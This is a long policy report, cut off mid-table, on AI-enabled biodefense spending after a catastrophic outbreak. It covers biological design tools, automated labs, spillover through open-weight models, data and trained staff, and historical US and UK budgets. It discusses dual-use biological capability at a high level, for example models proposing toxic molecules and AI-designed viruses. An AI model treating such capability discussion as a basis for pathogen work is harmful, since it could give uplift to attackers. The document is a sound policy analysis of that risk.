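# AI-Enabled Biodefense Spending after a Catastrophic Outbreak and Its Dual-Use Spillover

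## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Biodefense means preventing, detecting and responding to biological threats, whether a disease arises in nature, escapes from a laboratory or comes from a deliberate attack. Governments have often funded it in bursts, as the United States did after the anthrax letters of 2001 and many countries did during COVID-19. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now help design vaccines and drugs, and robots can run some of the experiments. If a catastrophic outbreak, meaning an epidemic with a death toll well above that of COVID-19, led governments to buy such tools on a very large scale, the tools might make people safer. But they might also make later attacks easier, and it is not obvious which effect would be larger.

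The question has four steps. First, an outbreak leads governments to spend much more on biodefense. Second, they put a large part of the new money into AI tools and the data and laboratories that go with them. Third, the tools improve defense, meaning that fewer people die in the next outbreak. Fourth, the tools, or the knowledge behind them, spread beyond the programs that paid for them to other people, some of whom may want to do harm.

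The answer changes if any link in this chain fails. If the money never comes, there will be little defensive benefit and little spillover. If governments buy masks and hospital beds instead of AI, safety may improve a good deal with almost no added danger. If AI designs a vaccine in days but trials and factories hold up the doses, the public bears the spillover risk for little benefit. If the tools stay with vetted users, even a modest defensive gain is probably worth having. Companies and universities are building many of the same tools anyway for ordinary medicine, so what matters is how much biodefense money adds to what defenders and attackers can do.

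Britain already has a small version of the second link. In October 2026 the government committed £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is to work on earlier detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic contributed up to £200 million, largely as computing, model credits and access to their models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). No catastrophic outbreak prompted the lab, so governments can evidently take this step without one, though an outbreak would change its scale and urgency.

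### The tools

A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug, antibody or diagnostic test used against a biological threat. The flu shot is an everyday example. Most of the AI tools at issue matter to defense because they might reduce the time it takes to develop a countermeasure that doctors can give to patients.

A biological foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on DNA, RNA or protein data, somewhat as they train a chatbot on text, and can then adapt to many prediction and design tasks. The standard harmless example is predicting a protein's shape. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds up, and the folded shape largely decides what the protein does and where a drug could attach. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, gives the example of ESMFold, which predicts the shape from the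 protein's sequence alone. Evo 2, a model for DNA, was trained on about nine trillion base pairs (the paired "letters" of the genetic code) from all the main branches of life.

A biological design tool is more specialized software, often containing a foundation model, that proposes or evaluates proteins, genomes or mutations. For example, a team might want an antibody, a protein the immune system uses to bind to a virus. The researchers would give the software the shape of the spot where the antibody should attach, get back candidates, and make the most promising ones in the laboratory. AlphaProteo does the closely related job of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. Chan and colleagues report that, across seven targets, its designs bound between 3 and 300 times more strongly than those from earlier methods.

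General chatbots are a separate category. They can search the literature and help plan an experiment, but they were not built to predict how proteins fold. Agents are making this distinction harder to maintain in practice. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses "agent" to mean a general model that also has planning, memory and outside tools and can carry out long workflows by itself. An agent may be able to run a biological design tool for a user who could not run it alone.

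In an automated laboratory, robots carry out the experiments and AI increasingly plans them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes laboratories that need little or no active human participation. In one system, BioMARS, a two-armed robot grows cells and moves them to fresh dishes, with results comparable to those of a person working by hand. Such laboratories are valuable because most computer-generated designs fail when tested. Scientists used Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, to design new versions of a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of the 302 designs were viable, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological risks. A robot that tests candidates around the clock and feeds the results back to the model can complete many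 more rounds of design and testing, but it does not shorten clinical trials. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that a promising drug molecule still has to pass through animal tests and trials in people.

### Dual-use, and the three channels of spillover

Dual-use means usable for both protection and harm. Software that ranks molecules by toxicity helps chemists reject bad drug candidates, but someone could use the same ranking to find poisons. Researchers demonstrated this by using a drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. Turning a candidate into a weapon would still take much more work. Chan and colleagues treat predicting a structure, designing a working protein, writing a whole genome and producing a dangerous organism as separate achievements. They found no published study in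 which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and researchers confirmed it in the laboratory.

Dual-use is also a matter of degree. Chan and colleagues put routine data analysis in their lowest risk tier and the automated execution of experiments in a high one. They put protein design in a higher tier when the user can also order synthetic DNA. Pathogen-agnostic defenses, which work without anyone knowing the pathogen, are the least dual-use. They include masks, broad sequencing of whatever is circulating, and air cleaning, where a better filter would be of little use to an attacker. A government with a large new budget therefore has some choice over how much dual-use capability it creates.

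Spillover is the spread of defensively funded tools, data and skills to people who could misuse them. It can happen through three channels.

Published methods and open-weight models are the quickest routes for spillover. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once the parameters are public, the developer can no longer monitor users, withdraw access or screen what the model produces. Openness of this kind is common. One survey that Chan and colleagues cite counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and looked closely at 57 of the most advanced. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open-source, and a tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with how accessible it was. The lack of correlation suggests that most developers don't consider misuse when deciding how open to make their tools. Wei,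 Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, call the situation a "dual-use dilemma" because anyone can download and use the same model as a university laboratory.

Funding rules can push the same way. One British grant scheme for AI datasets and automated laboratories pays up to 100 percent of eligible costs on its non-commercial track if the outputs are openly accessible, and typically up to 50 percent on its commercial track, according to GrantFinder's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Open to UK Organisations*. The scheme is not specific to biodefense. Its terms reflect the normal and mostly sensible principle that the public should be able to use what it paid for, but a biodefense program that adopted them unchanged would directly fund spillover.

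Datasets are the second channel. Many viral genomes are already public. The Belfer Center describes three large databases, in the United States, Japan and Europe, that archive them with the host, place and date of each sample. A crash program would mainly add laboratory results that connect changes in a virus's genes to changes in its behavior. Vaccine makers want these results because they show which future variants might escape a vaccine, but the same results could guide someone who wanted a vaccine to fail. Automated laboratories would produce such data in bulk, which would also add to the first channel because better data makes better models.

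Spillover also includes trained people and the equipment they know how to use. Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that papers don't fully convey. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists the difficulty of acquiring this knowledge among the main historical safeguards against catastrophic misuse. A large biodefense program teaches the skill to more people and opens more places to practice it. Almost none of these people will want to harm anyone, but an insider who does can get around identity checks and monitoring that would stop a stranger. The biodefense specialist Robert Kadlec concluded that governments should treat the spread of high-containment laboratories as a security problem as well as a medical one, according to a summary of his work by the Center for Global Security Research (2026) for a workshop at Lawrence Livermore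 National Laboratory.

Automation complicates this channel because it moves some of the skill from people into machines and software that others can buy. How far this has gone is disputed, and the two assessments cited here are expert judgments rather than measurements. The Belfer Center judges that physical barriers still matter but are weakening. Participants in the Livermore workshop thought that making a usable biological weapon would probably remain too hard for individuals and small apocalyptic groups, even with AI (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Biosecurity 2026*).

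Measuring dual-use spillover means measuring uplift. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), defines uplift by comparing the biological harm a person could do with and without an AI system. A person without the system still has textbooks, search engines and every other model on the internet, so a government-funded tool that only matches those adds no uplift. The other quantity of interest is the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance and its availability to many users. A long lag gives defenders time to use a new tool to develop vaccines and detectors before it is widely available.

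### Natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks

Official definitions usually group the three origins together. The British government describes its billion-pound *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* as protection against deliberate, accidental and natural incidents, and participants at the Livermore workshop expected future pandemics of all three kinds. Much of the response is the same whatever the origin, since patients need treatment and healthy people need vaccines, but the spending that follows may well differ depending on the origin.

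After a natural outbreak, the obvious purchases are vaccines and surveillance of people and animals. A deliberate attack would add demand for forensics to identify the attacker. It would probably also increase secrecy, which would slow publication even as more people were trained in sensitive work. A laboratory accident would be a reason to restrict research, though perhaps not AI research. The White House released a policy in July 2026 to stop high-risk life-sciences work, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it does not restrict purely computational research unless an "entity of concern", such as a rival country, is involved. A government could therefore respond to an accident by cutting back experiments on live viruses and paying for more AI models.

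Legislators may also have to write the first budgets before anyone knows the outbreak's origin. That would matter less if the same defenses worked equally well against every threat, which has been the assumption behind the American "all hazards" strategy. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense-policy outlet, argues that this assumption no longer holds because adversaries can now use AI to design threats that evade the surveillance and drugs built for natural pathogens. If so, defenses funded after a natural pandemic could protect a country poorly against an attack. The argument applies less to masks and clean air, which do not depend on recognizing the pathogen.

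### Four answers

People defend four answers to the question as a whole.

- Governments should spend heavily, because defenders who get the best AI early will stay ahead of those who would misuse it; the Bipartisan Commission and OpenAI, in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), both take roughly this line.
- The build-out would help attackers first, because the offense-defense balance (how much an attacker's effort achieves compared with the same effort by a defender) currently favors attack in biology.
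- The money will not last, because political interest fades: Buchanan and colleagues describe nearly 30 years of a "boom-and-bust cycle" in White House attention to biosecurity.
- The outcome depends on what governments buy and who gets access to it, so they should put protective technologies first and give the riskier tools only to vetted users under conditions, an arrangement known as managed access.

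The second answer relies on an asymmetry that Dario Amodei describes in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Pathogens spread by themselves, whereas detection, vaccination and treatment must be organized very quickly across whole populations. But Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also wants investment in air disinfection, early detection and rapid vaccines, and he thinks better technology could conceivably shift the balance. The asymmetry is a reason to expect less from defensive spending, but showing that the spending would help attackers also requires evidence about the fourth link, that the tools reach attackers and make a difference when they do.

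The answers also don't exclude one another. Someone can believe that AI-designed vaccines will work and still expect the funding to end; the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board found in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) that a decade of investment had failed to keep pace with rising pandemic risk. A short boom might even be the worst case, because published models and data stay public after the budget is gone, while factories, stockpiles and trained response teams need funding every year. That possibility strengthens the case for controlling access from the start. Both the guardrails that NTI proposes for biological design tools and the nine measures from the research organization RAND that Axios describes in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) aim to do this.

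No outbreak on the catastrophic scale has happened since AI tools of this kind appeared, so all the evidence is indirect. The evidence on whether funding would follow such an outbreak, and what it would buy, comes from budget records after past outbreaks and attacks, existing AI biodefense programs, simulated crises and expert forecasts. Laboratory experiments and development timelines help in estimating how much AI speeds up countermeasures. The evidence on spillover comes from the American biodefense expansion after 2001, tests of how much AI helps an attacker, and tests of how well safeguards hold. Formal models are meant to weigh the gains against the spillover, but their builders have to assume most of the numbers.

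## Budget records: what governments spent after past outbreaks and attacks

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. At least 22 people fell ill and five died. The United States then raised its yearly biodefense spending about fivefold and kept it near that level for at least a decade. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. The government spent far more on that emergency than it had ever spent on biodefense, but Congress turned down most of what the White House requested to prepare for the next pandemic.

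The death toll is therefore a poor predictor of how much governments spend afterward, and whether the funding is short-term or sustained matters as much as the amount. Emergency budgets mostly buy doses and tests, while biological foundation models, the datasets used to build them and automated laboratories need years of funding. Spending on COVID-19 fit the cycle of panic and neglect that preparedness specialists often describe, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest once it ends. Spending in the years after 2001 did not fit this pattern well.

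### The anthrax letters

No federal office keeps an official total of US health security spending. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, found that neither Congress nor the White House budget office tracks it as a whole. The totals come from private analysts who went through each agency's budget documents and decided for themselves what to count.

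The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007), the most detailed count for the early years. The US fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2002 began on October 1, 2001, during the attacks.

| Department or agency | 2001 | 2002 | 2004 | 2006 |
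|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 324 | 2,980 | 3,704 | 4,090 |
| Defense | 734 | 1,046 | 1,246 | 1,679 |
| Homeland Security (and predecessor programs) | 40 | 85 | 1,038 | 523 |
| Project BioShield | – | – | 885 | – |
| Agriculture | 7 | 42 | 111 | 247 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 20 | 155 | 114 | 103 |
| Postal Service | 175 | 587 | 0 | 0 |
| State | 20 | 49 | 46 | 37 |
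| All others | 7 | 26 | 62 | 43 |
| **Total** | **1,327** | **4,970** | **7,206** | **6,722** |

Congress credited Project BioShield, a ten-year fund for buying medical countermeasures, with large sums in single years, which makes some annual totals jump. The 2001 column probably already includes some emergency money, since the Postal Service had little reason to spend $175 million on biodefense before the anthrax letters arrived. Without that item, the 2001 total is about $1.15 billion, and it rises nearly sixfold by 2006.

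Health and Human Services, the civilian health department, received 87 percent of the increase between 2001 and 2003. It first spent heavily on response. In fiscal 2002 its public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), put $940 million into state and local health departments, $645 million into the national stockpile of drugs and vaccines, and $512 million into smallpox preparations. Large research funding followed a year later. By fiscal 2008, if Congress granted that year's request, research would account for more than 40 percent of everything spent since 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Efforts to stop anyone acquiring biological weapons had received less than 2 percent.

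*Avoiding the Plague*, a report by the defense think tank CSBA, estimated federal biodefense spending at about $8 billion in fiscal 2007, roughly 330 percent more than before the attacks, adjusted for inflation. It judged that significant waste had accompanied the rapid increase. The best-known failure was the first BioShield contract. The government promised VaxGen, a small company that had never made a successful vaccine, $877 million for a new anthrax vaccine, then canceled the order two years later.

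### The disputed starting figure

Published accounts disagree about how much the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, was spending on biodefense before the attacks. Harris (2008), in *The Killers in the Lab*, gives $53 million for 2001. Leonard Cole, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point a decade after the attacks, gives $200 million. Both report that spending rose to about $1.6 billion a year, which is a thirtyfold increase by Harris's figures and an eightfold increase by Cole's.

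The two figures almost certainly belong to different years. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) ran the program for NIH. Its reply to critics, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), lists $42 million for fiscal 2001 and $187 million for fiscal 2002. *Bioterrorism*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, gives an NIH estimate of $49.7 million for fiscal 2001. In an interview quoted in *A race for new therapies, diagnostics, vaccines*, Anthony Fauci, who then directed NIAID, recalled spending $50 million to $75 million in 2000 and 2001, followed by a supplement of about $155 million in 2002. Adding the supplement to the earlier spending level gives roughly $200 million for 2002.

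Cole's baseline therefore seems to include the first emergency money that followed the attacks, and the figure near $50 million is the better measure of spending before the attacks. The small gap between $42 million and $53 million may only reflect whether an analyst counted one institute or all of NIH.

NIH's biodefense funding jumped to $1.75 billion in fiscal 2003. The agency planned to spend about a third each on drug and vaccine development, basic and clinical research, and building regional centers with high-containment laboratories, according to Government Executive's *NIH seeks to sustain increased biological defense funding* (2002). Officials already worried that they could not sustain this funding, because the White House budget office had promised to examine new research requests closely.

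### A decade on the plateau

Most of the funding continued. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) excludes programs that protect soldiers and have no civilian use, so its totals are somewhat lower than the Center's. It puts spending at $5.8 billion in fiscal 2006 and $5.6 billion in fiscal 2012. Prices rose by about 14 percent over those years, so the budget shrank in real terms, but slowly, even without a second attack to renew the alarm.

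Preparedness grants fell by a larger percentage than research funding. NIAID's biodefense research fell 18 percent, from $1.6 billion in fiscal 2004 to $1.3 billion in 2012. CDC's grants to state and local health departments fell 30 percent from their 2002 level, and grants that prepare hospitals for a surge of patients fell about 27 percent from 2003. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) reports that the hospital program's budget kept shrinking until 2018. The historical survey *Giants on Clay Feet* describes the post-2001 spending on state and local public health laboratories as a "brief surge".

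These differences are not enormous, but they fit the worry that a short boom could be the worst case. Research, which produces most of the dual-use tools and skills, kept more of its money than hospitals and local health departments.

Sell and Watson counted $78.8 billion in biodefense funding over fourteen fiscal years, including the request for 2014, but only $13.9 billion of it was for programs with no other purpose. The rest also paid for work such as ordinary infectious-disease research and disaster response. The wide range of uses probably helped the budget survive, because not all of its beneficiaries depended on fear of an attack. Part of the apparent growth, however, was general public health money under a different name.

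### COVID-19: the emergency purchases

Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and buy COVID-19 vaccines, began in May 2020 with a budget of about $10 billion, which grew to roughly $18 billion by the end of the year. It paid companies to run trials and build production lines at the same time, and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Under Pfizer's first contract, for example, the government would pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized the vaccine.

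Warp Speed was a purchase, with no yearly budget line to continue after the doses arrived, although it left companies with factories and experience. It is good evidence that a frightened government can commit billions to an unproven technology within weeks. But the government knew exactly what it wanted to buy and could tell from a trial whether it had got it. A general-purpose biological model would be harder to specify in an order and to evaluate.

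Very little of the COVID-19 money went to computing or AI. In March 2020 the White House, the Department of Energy and IBM organized the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. Companies, universities and national laboratories donated time, mostly on supercomputers they already had, to more than a hundred research projects, including searches for molecules that might attach to the virus's proteins. The roughly $2 trillion relief law Congress passed that month gave the Energy Department's science office just under $100 million to open its facilities, including computers, to work on the virus. It also gave CDC at least $500 million to modernize its data systems, which had more to do with putting hospital reports in a usable format than with AI.

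The low AI share reflects the technology available in 2020 as well as governments' choices. AlphaFold 2, which made accurate protein-structure prediction routine, did not appear until that November, and officials had no AI product to order that compared with a vaccine. Officials writing an emergency budget today would have many more products to choose from, and companies eager to sell them. We therefore cannot infer from the record how large the AI share would be next time. The record suggests that donated computing may arrive before public money, much as AI companies' contributions make up a large part of Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab.

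### The plan that Congress did not fund

In September 2021, the White House began trying to move from emergency response to lasting preparedness, arguing in *Biden Administration to Transform Capabilities for Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) that preventing a pandemic costs little compared with suffering one. BloombergQuint's *White House proposes 65 billion plan to combat future pandemics* reported that the plan called for about $65 billion over seven to ten years, including $24.2 billion for vaccines, and for a single "Mission Control" office in the health department to manage it. That is $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year, at least as much in nominal dollars as the whole annual biodefense budget of the mid-2000s.

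Congress never appropriated anything like it. In March 2022 it left $22.5 billion of requested COVID-19 money out of a large spending bill, and the White House began winding down a program that paid for uninsured people's tests and treatment, according to Michigan Public (2022). That autumn Congress left out almost $27 billion requested for COVID-19 and monkeypox, according to Ruoff and Murphy's *Federal Covid Response Shrinks as New Funding Stalls in Congress*. Both requests were mainly for outbreaks then under way, so Congress's refusal to pay for a hypothetical one is less surprising.

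The administration still raised its preparedness request, to $88 billion over five years, in October 2022, according to the American Hospital Association's *Administration releases national biodefense strategy* (2022). Two months later, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a White House pandemic office and a small program to help recruit infectious-disease doctors. Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022) noted that the act provided no major new money for preparedness. The administration next requested $20 billion over five years, more than half of it for CDC and for state and local health departments. Congress had still not passed that year's spending bills in January 2024, according to Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic* (2024).

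The bills that lawmakers finally agreed on that March included modest increases. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the federal agency that helps companies bring countermeasures to market, was set to receive $65 million more, and the national stockpile $15 million more. The same package took back $4.3 billion in earlier COVID-19 funding, Axios (2024) reported.

Before the anthrax letters, Congress had also authorized money that it did not provide. A 2000 law authorized $221 million to address the medical consequences of a bioterrorist attack, but GAO found that no specific appropriation followed. A published plan, or even a law that authorizes spending, is therefore weak evidence that the government will provide the money.

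### Cancellations in 2025

One preparedness program, the Antiviral Program for Pandemics, did start with substantial funding. The administration announced it in June 2021 with $3.2 billion from a relief law that Congress had passed in March. The program aimed to speed up the development of pills against COVID-19 and to find drugs for whole families of viruses before one of them caused a pandemic. In 2022 NIAID announced about $577 million for nine research centers. One of them, ASAP Discovery, received about $68 million and planned from the start to combine AI with protein structures. It is probably the closest thing in the COVID-19 budgets to the AI-enabled biodefense that a future spending boom might fund.

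NIH ended the centers' funding in March 2025, saying that the pandemic was over. This was an odd reason to close laboratories whose longer-term task was to prepare for other viruses. But COVID-19 relief money had paid for the centers, and officials who saw COVID-19 as finished could treat everything funded by that money as finished too.

In August 2025 the health department announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections like COVID-19 and flu. Most vaccine researchers disagreed, and valued the technology because manufacturers can quickly change a vaccine's target. Less than five years after the first doses, the government was withdrawing from the technology that Operation Warp Speed had made famous.

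The administration asked Congress to cut the health department's budget by $33 billion for fiscal 2026, but Congress raised the department's discretionary funding by $210 million, according to the CT Mirror. The Congressional Research Service (2026) calculated that CDC's core public health budget for that year is $9.227 billion, 0.2 percent less than the year before. Agency totals alone would leave out much of what happened in 2025, because a research program can lose its funding while its agency's budget stays nearly level.

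### Ebola and the European response

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 killed more than 11,000 people, almost all of them in West Africa. Two patients died in the United States. Fear of a foreign disease was evidently enough to get a divided Congress to act within a few weeks. That December it appropriated about $5.4 billion in emergency funds, most of what the White House had requested, for the response in Africa, preparations at American hospitals, and research.

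The money also became a reserve for the next emergency. When Zika spread in 2016 and Congress had not yet agreed on new funds, the administration moved about $510 million from the Ebola account to the Zika response. This was sensible, but it took money from work meant to prevent another Ebola epidemic.

The European Union responded to COVID-19 by creating a permanent body, the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority, in September 2021. It gave the authority €6 billion for 2022 to 2027, mostly from existing programs. The authority has paid manufacturers to keep vaccine production capacity ready between emergencies. The EU therefore kept more of its preparedness effort than the United States did. But in 2024 European governments cut about €1 billion from the EU's health program, one of the authority's main sources of money, to make room for other priorities such as aid to Ukraine.

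International aid is a partial exception to the cycle of panic and neglect. *Follow the money*, a study of financing for health security, found that donors disbursed more than $165 billion for preparedness and capacity-building between 2016 and 2022, at a fairly steady rate. But the study period starts after the Ebola emergency and ends during COVID-19, so it would miss any decline after the pandemic. According to *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*, the Pandemic Fund, which G20 governments launched in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare, had awarded $1.4 billion in grants after three rounds but had reached only about half of its $2 billion fundraising goal by early 2025.

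### Why the money lasted after 2001

Hostile intent is the obvious explanation, because an attacker can strike again on purpose and a politician who cuts defenses before a second attack will get the blame. The anthrax letters also arrived within weeks of the September 11 hijackings, when Congress was ready to fund almost any defense against terrorism. NIAID cited both events as the reason for its new funding. It is therefore impossible to say how much Congress would have spent in response to five anthrax deaths in an ordinary year.

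Natural threats can also prompt large spending, though hostile intent may help sustain a budget once it exists. Separately from its biodefense totals, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recorded nearly $8 billion in American spending on pandemic and avian influenza by fiscal 2008, even though the avian flu strain that worried officials had not infected anyone in the United States.

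The department that receives the money may matter more, but the evidence is mixed. Members of Congress tend to protect security agencies, and in Sell and Watson's civilian count the Defense Department's share rose by 58 percent between fiscal 2006 and 2012, while the health department's fell by 5 percent. But Homeland Security, also a security department, lost about 40 percent over the same period, though its figures are incomplete. And the health department received most of the original increase, yet could not get the pandemic plan funded twenty years later.

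A program's position inside a department may matter more than the department's name. The number of NIAID biodefense project grants rose from 95 in 2001 to an estimated 887 in 2005, which gave hundreds of scientists and their universities a reason to defend the budget. But in 2005 more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that biodefense had diverted money from other research. NIAID replied that if NIH had not received the new funds, the administration would have given them to the Defense Department or Homeland Security. NIAID was defending its own program, but its figures do show that funding for other research also rose.

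The NIH increase also went into the institute's regular yearly budget, which tends to continue unless Congress cuts it, whereas most COVID-19 money came through emergency laws and needed renewal to continue. This partly explains the different outcomes, but not why Congress put the money in the regular budget in only one case.

Political backlash best explains what happened in 2025. COVID-19 policy had divided Americans over closures, masks and vaccine mandates as the anthrax letters never had, and the canceled projects used mRNA, the technology that vaccine opponents disliked most. Backlash also affected the earlier requests, which Republicans resisted. But Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2021 and 2022, when the $65 billion plan had its best chance. Some House Democrats rejected a smaller COVID-19 package in March 2022 because it would have taken back money promised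 to their states. Fatigue and competition from other priorities seem to have stopped the plan before hostility to vaccines became government policy.

We cannot use these cases to distinguish between the explanations with any confidence. The anthrax letters differed from COVID-19 in intent, in how Congress supplied the money and in how divided the public was. They also happened two decades apart, under different presidents and with very different levels of public debt. Adding Ebola and avian flu makes four American cases, still fewer than the plausible causes. A reasonable guess, though not a finding, is that a deliberate attack would produce more lasting funding than a natural outbreak of the same size, especially if the money went into the regular budgets of agencies with many grantees.

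A larger budget does not prove better protection. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* noted that the United States was due to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, but its authors knew of no quantitative assessment of how much such spending had reduced the chance of an attack or a pandemic.

### A much deadlier outbreak

All of these budgets came from governments that were still functioning. The US government could run a deficit of about $3.1 trillion in fiscal 2020 because investors kept lending, tax offices kept operating and most essential workers kept going to work. Even then, it could not immediately buy enough masks or testing supplies, because the factories did not exist or were in countries that wanted the goods for themselves.

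A catastrophic outbreak could leave many technicians, truck drivers and power-plant operators sick, dead or afraid to leave home. A government could then approve a trillion dollars for biodefense and find few people able to do the work. AI and laboratory robots might replace some of the missing labor, which would give governments more reason to buy them, but they would still need electricity, chips, chemical supplies and people to repair them.

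The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa gives a small indication of what happens when an epidemic overwhelms a state. World Bank researchers estimated that Ebola killed about 8 percent of Liberia's doctors, nurses and midwives. Liberia depended on foreign money, laboratories and staff rather than greatly expanding its own biodefense. Emergency funds approved by Congress in the United States, where Ebola killed two people, paid for much of this help.

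Spending may therefore rise with an outbreak's severity only up to some unknown point, then fall as the government loses the ability to raise or use money. Countries that escaped the worst could still spend heavily, as the United States did in 2014, and might pay for the new models and laboratories. If a pandemic hit every rich country hard at the same time, there would be no such outside donor.

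## Programs under way: who already pays for AI biodefense, and how much

After a catastrophic outbreak, a government would probably fund existing organizations first, because setting up a new one takes months. Several now work on AI biodefense. Britain is founding its AI Biosecurity Lab, the US Army has a new strategy, and OpenAI lets approved defenders use a biology model for free. The people behind these efforts mostly cite a fear that AI will make biological attacks easier.

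These sums are easy to misread because Congress may never appropriate what a president requests, as happened with the $65 billion pandemic plan, and agencies spend appropriated money over several years. Most of the sums meant specifically for AI biodefense have only been announced so far.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

John Healey, Britain's finance minister, announced the lab on October 24, 2026, four days before his Budget. The lab's £100 million of public money is part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The other £65 million is for disease surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The government named no director, site or start date (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026), and it gave no period for the £100 million. If spread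 over five years, the money would come to £20 million a year.

The two AI companies have promised up to twice as much as the government, none of it in cash. OpenAI is to give £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is to give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The Treasury describes the whole £200 million as model credits, so they presumably make up most of it, though neither the Treasury nor the Cabinet Office gave a breakdown.

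A credit lets the lab run a company's models without paying, up to a stated value. Credits help an organization that would otherwise have to buy the computing, but they cannot pay a virologist or equip a laboratory, and they usually work only with the donor's own products. If the companies counted the credits at list price, the gift probably costs them well under £200 million, because serving one more customer costs an AI company less than it charges. Donations of this kind are becoming common. Earlier in October, the chipmaker Nvidia had pledged $250 million in computing power to British AI safety research.

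The lab's first two tasks are earlier detection and faster development of countermeasures. For detection, it can work with the agencies that monitor human and animal disease and with the government's defense laboratory. For countermeasures, Basecamp Research, a London company, will provide its biology models and technical help. Google DeepMind's scientists will join research projects, but the company has promised only to "look to provide" access to its Gemini and specialized science models. Britain's medicines regulator will work with the lab on rules for AI-designed medicines. That work could matter more than any of the models if approval is the main delay for new drugs.

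The lab will be an independent nonprofit run much like the AI Security Institute, the British body that tests advanced AI models. The government hopes philanthropists will add to the lab's funds. A nonprofit like this could probably spend emergency money faster than a government department. But the Cabinet Office did not say which of the lab's models, data and methods would be published, and that choice will probably affect spillover more than the size of the budget will.

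### American staff cuts and the return of the pandemic office

By the end of Joe Biden's presidency, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security. The Washington Post reported in August 2026 that this team shrank rapidly after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, and that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The article, which also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), relies largely on anonymous former officials. According to these officials, the people who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field.

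The administration also removed everyone from the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created in the White House in 2022. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration reopened the office in spring 2026, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The timing fits the cycle of panic and neglect, but Ebola may not have been the only reason. Officials were also growing more worried about AI that spring, after new models proved able to break into computer networks.

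The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, did not treat the reorganization as a decline. Its reply to the Post, *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, noted that administrations have always organized this work differently. The Trump administration had moved pandemic preparedness into the National Security Council, which already handled other biodefense work, and the Atlantic Council thought that keeping the two separate had divided the effort. But it still concluded that the White House had too few people left to do the job.

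The shortage of experts matters for spillover as well as for defense. Trump ordered officials to revise a policy on screening buyers of synthetic DNA by August 2025, and a year after that deadline they had not published a new version. A White House official told the Post that the administration was strengthening the old policy, which it considered inadequate. Congress can restore a budget in one vote, but rebuilding a staff that knows which funded projects are dangerous takes much longer, so spending could surge before the people needed to supervise it are in place.

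There were signs of renewed interest by the summer. OpenAI had briefed the White House and about six agencies on biological risks. At the Pentagon, a former health official who had led Operation Warp Speed was helping to use AI to develop new defenses faster. Part of that work involves analyzing billions of small changes to antibodies to learn how to respond to new forms of the coronavirus.

### What the health department asked for

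Little of this interest appears in the civilian budget. For fiscal 2027 the president requested $3.3 billion for the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that contains BARDA and the national stockpile. That is $355 million less than Congress enacted for 2026. The main budget lines, in millions of dollars, come from ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*.

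| Budget line | 2025 final | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
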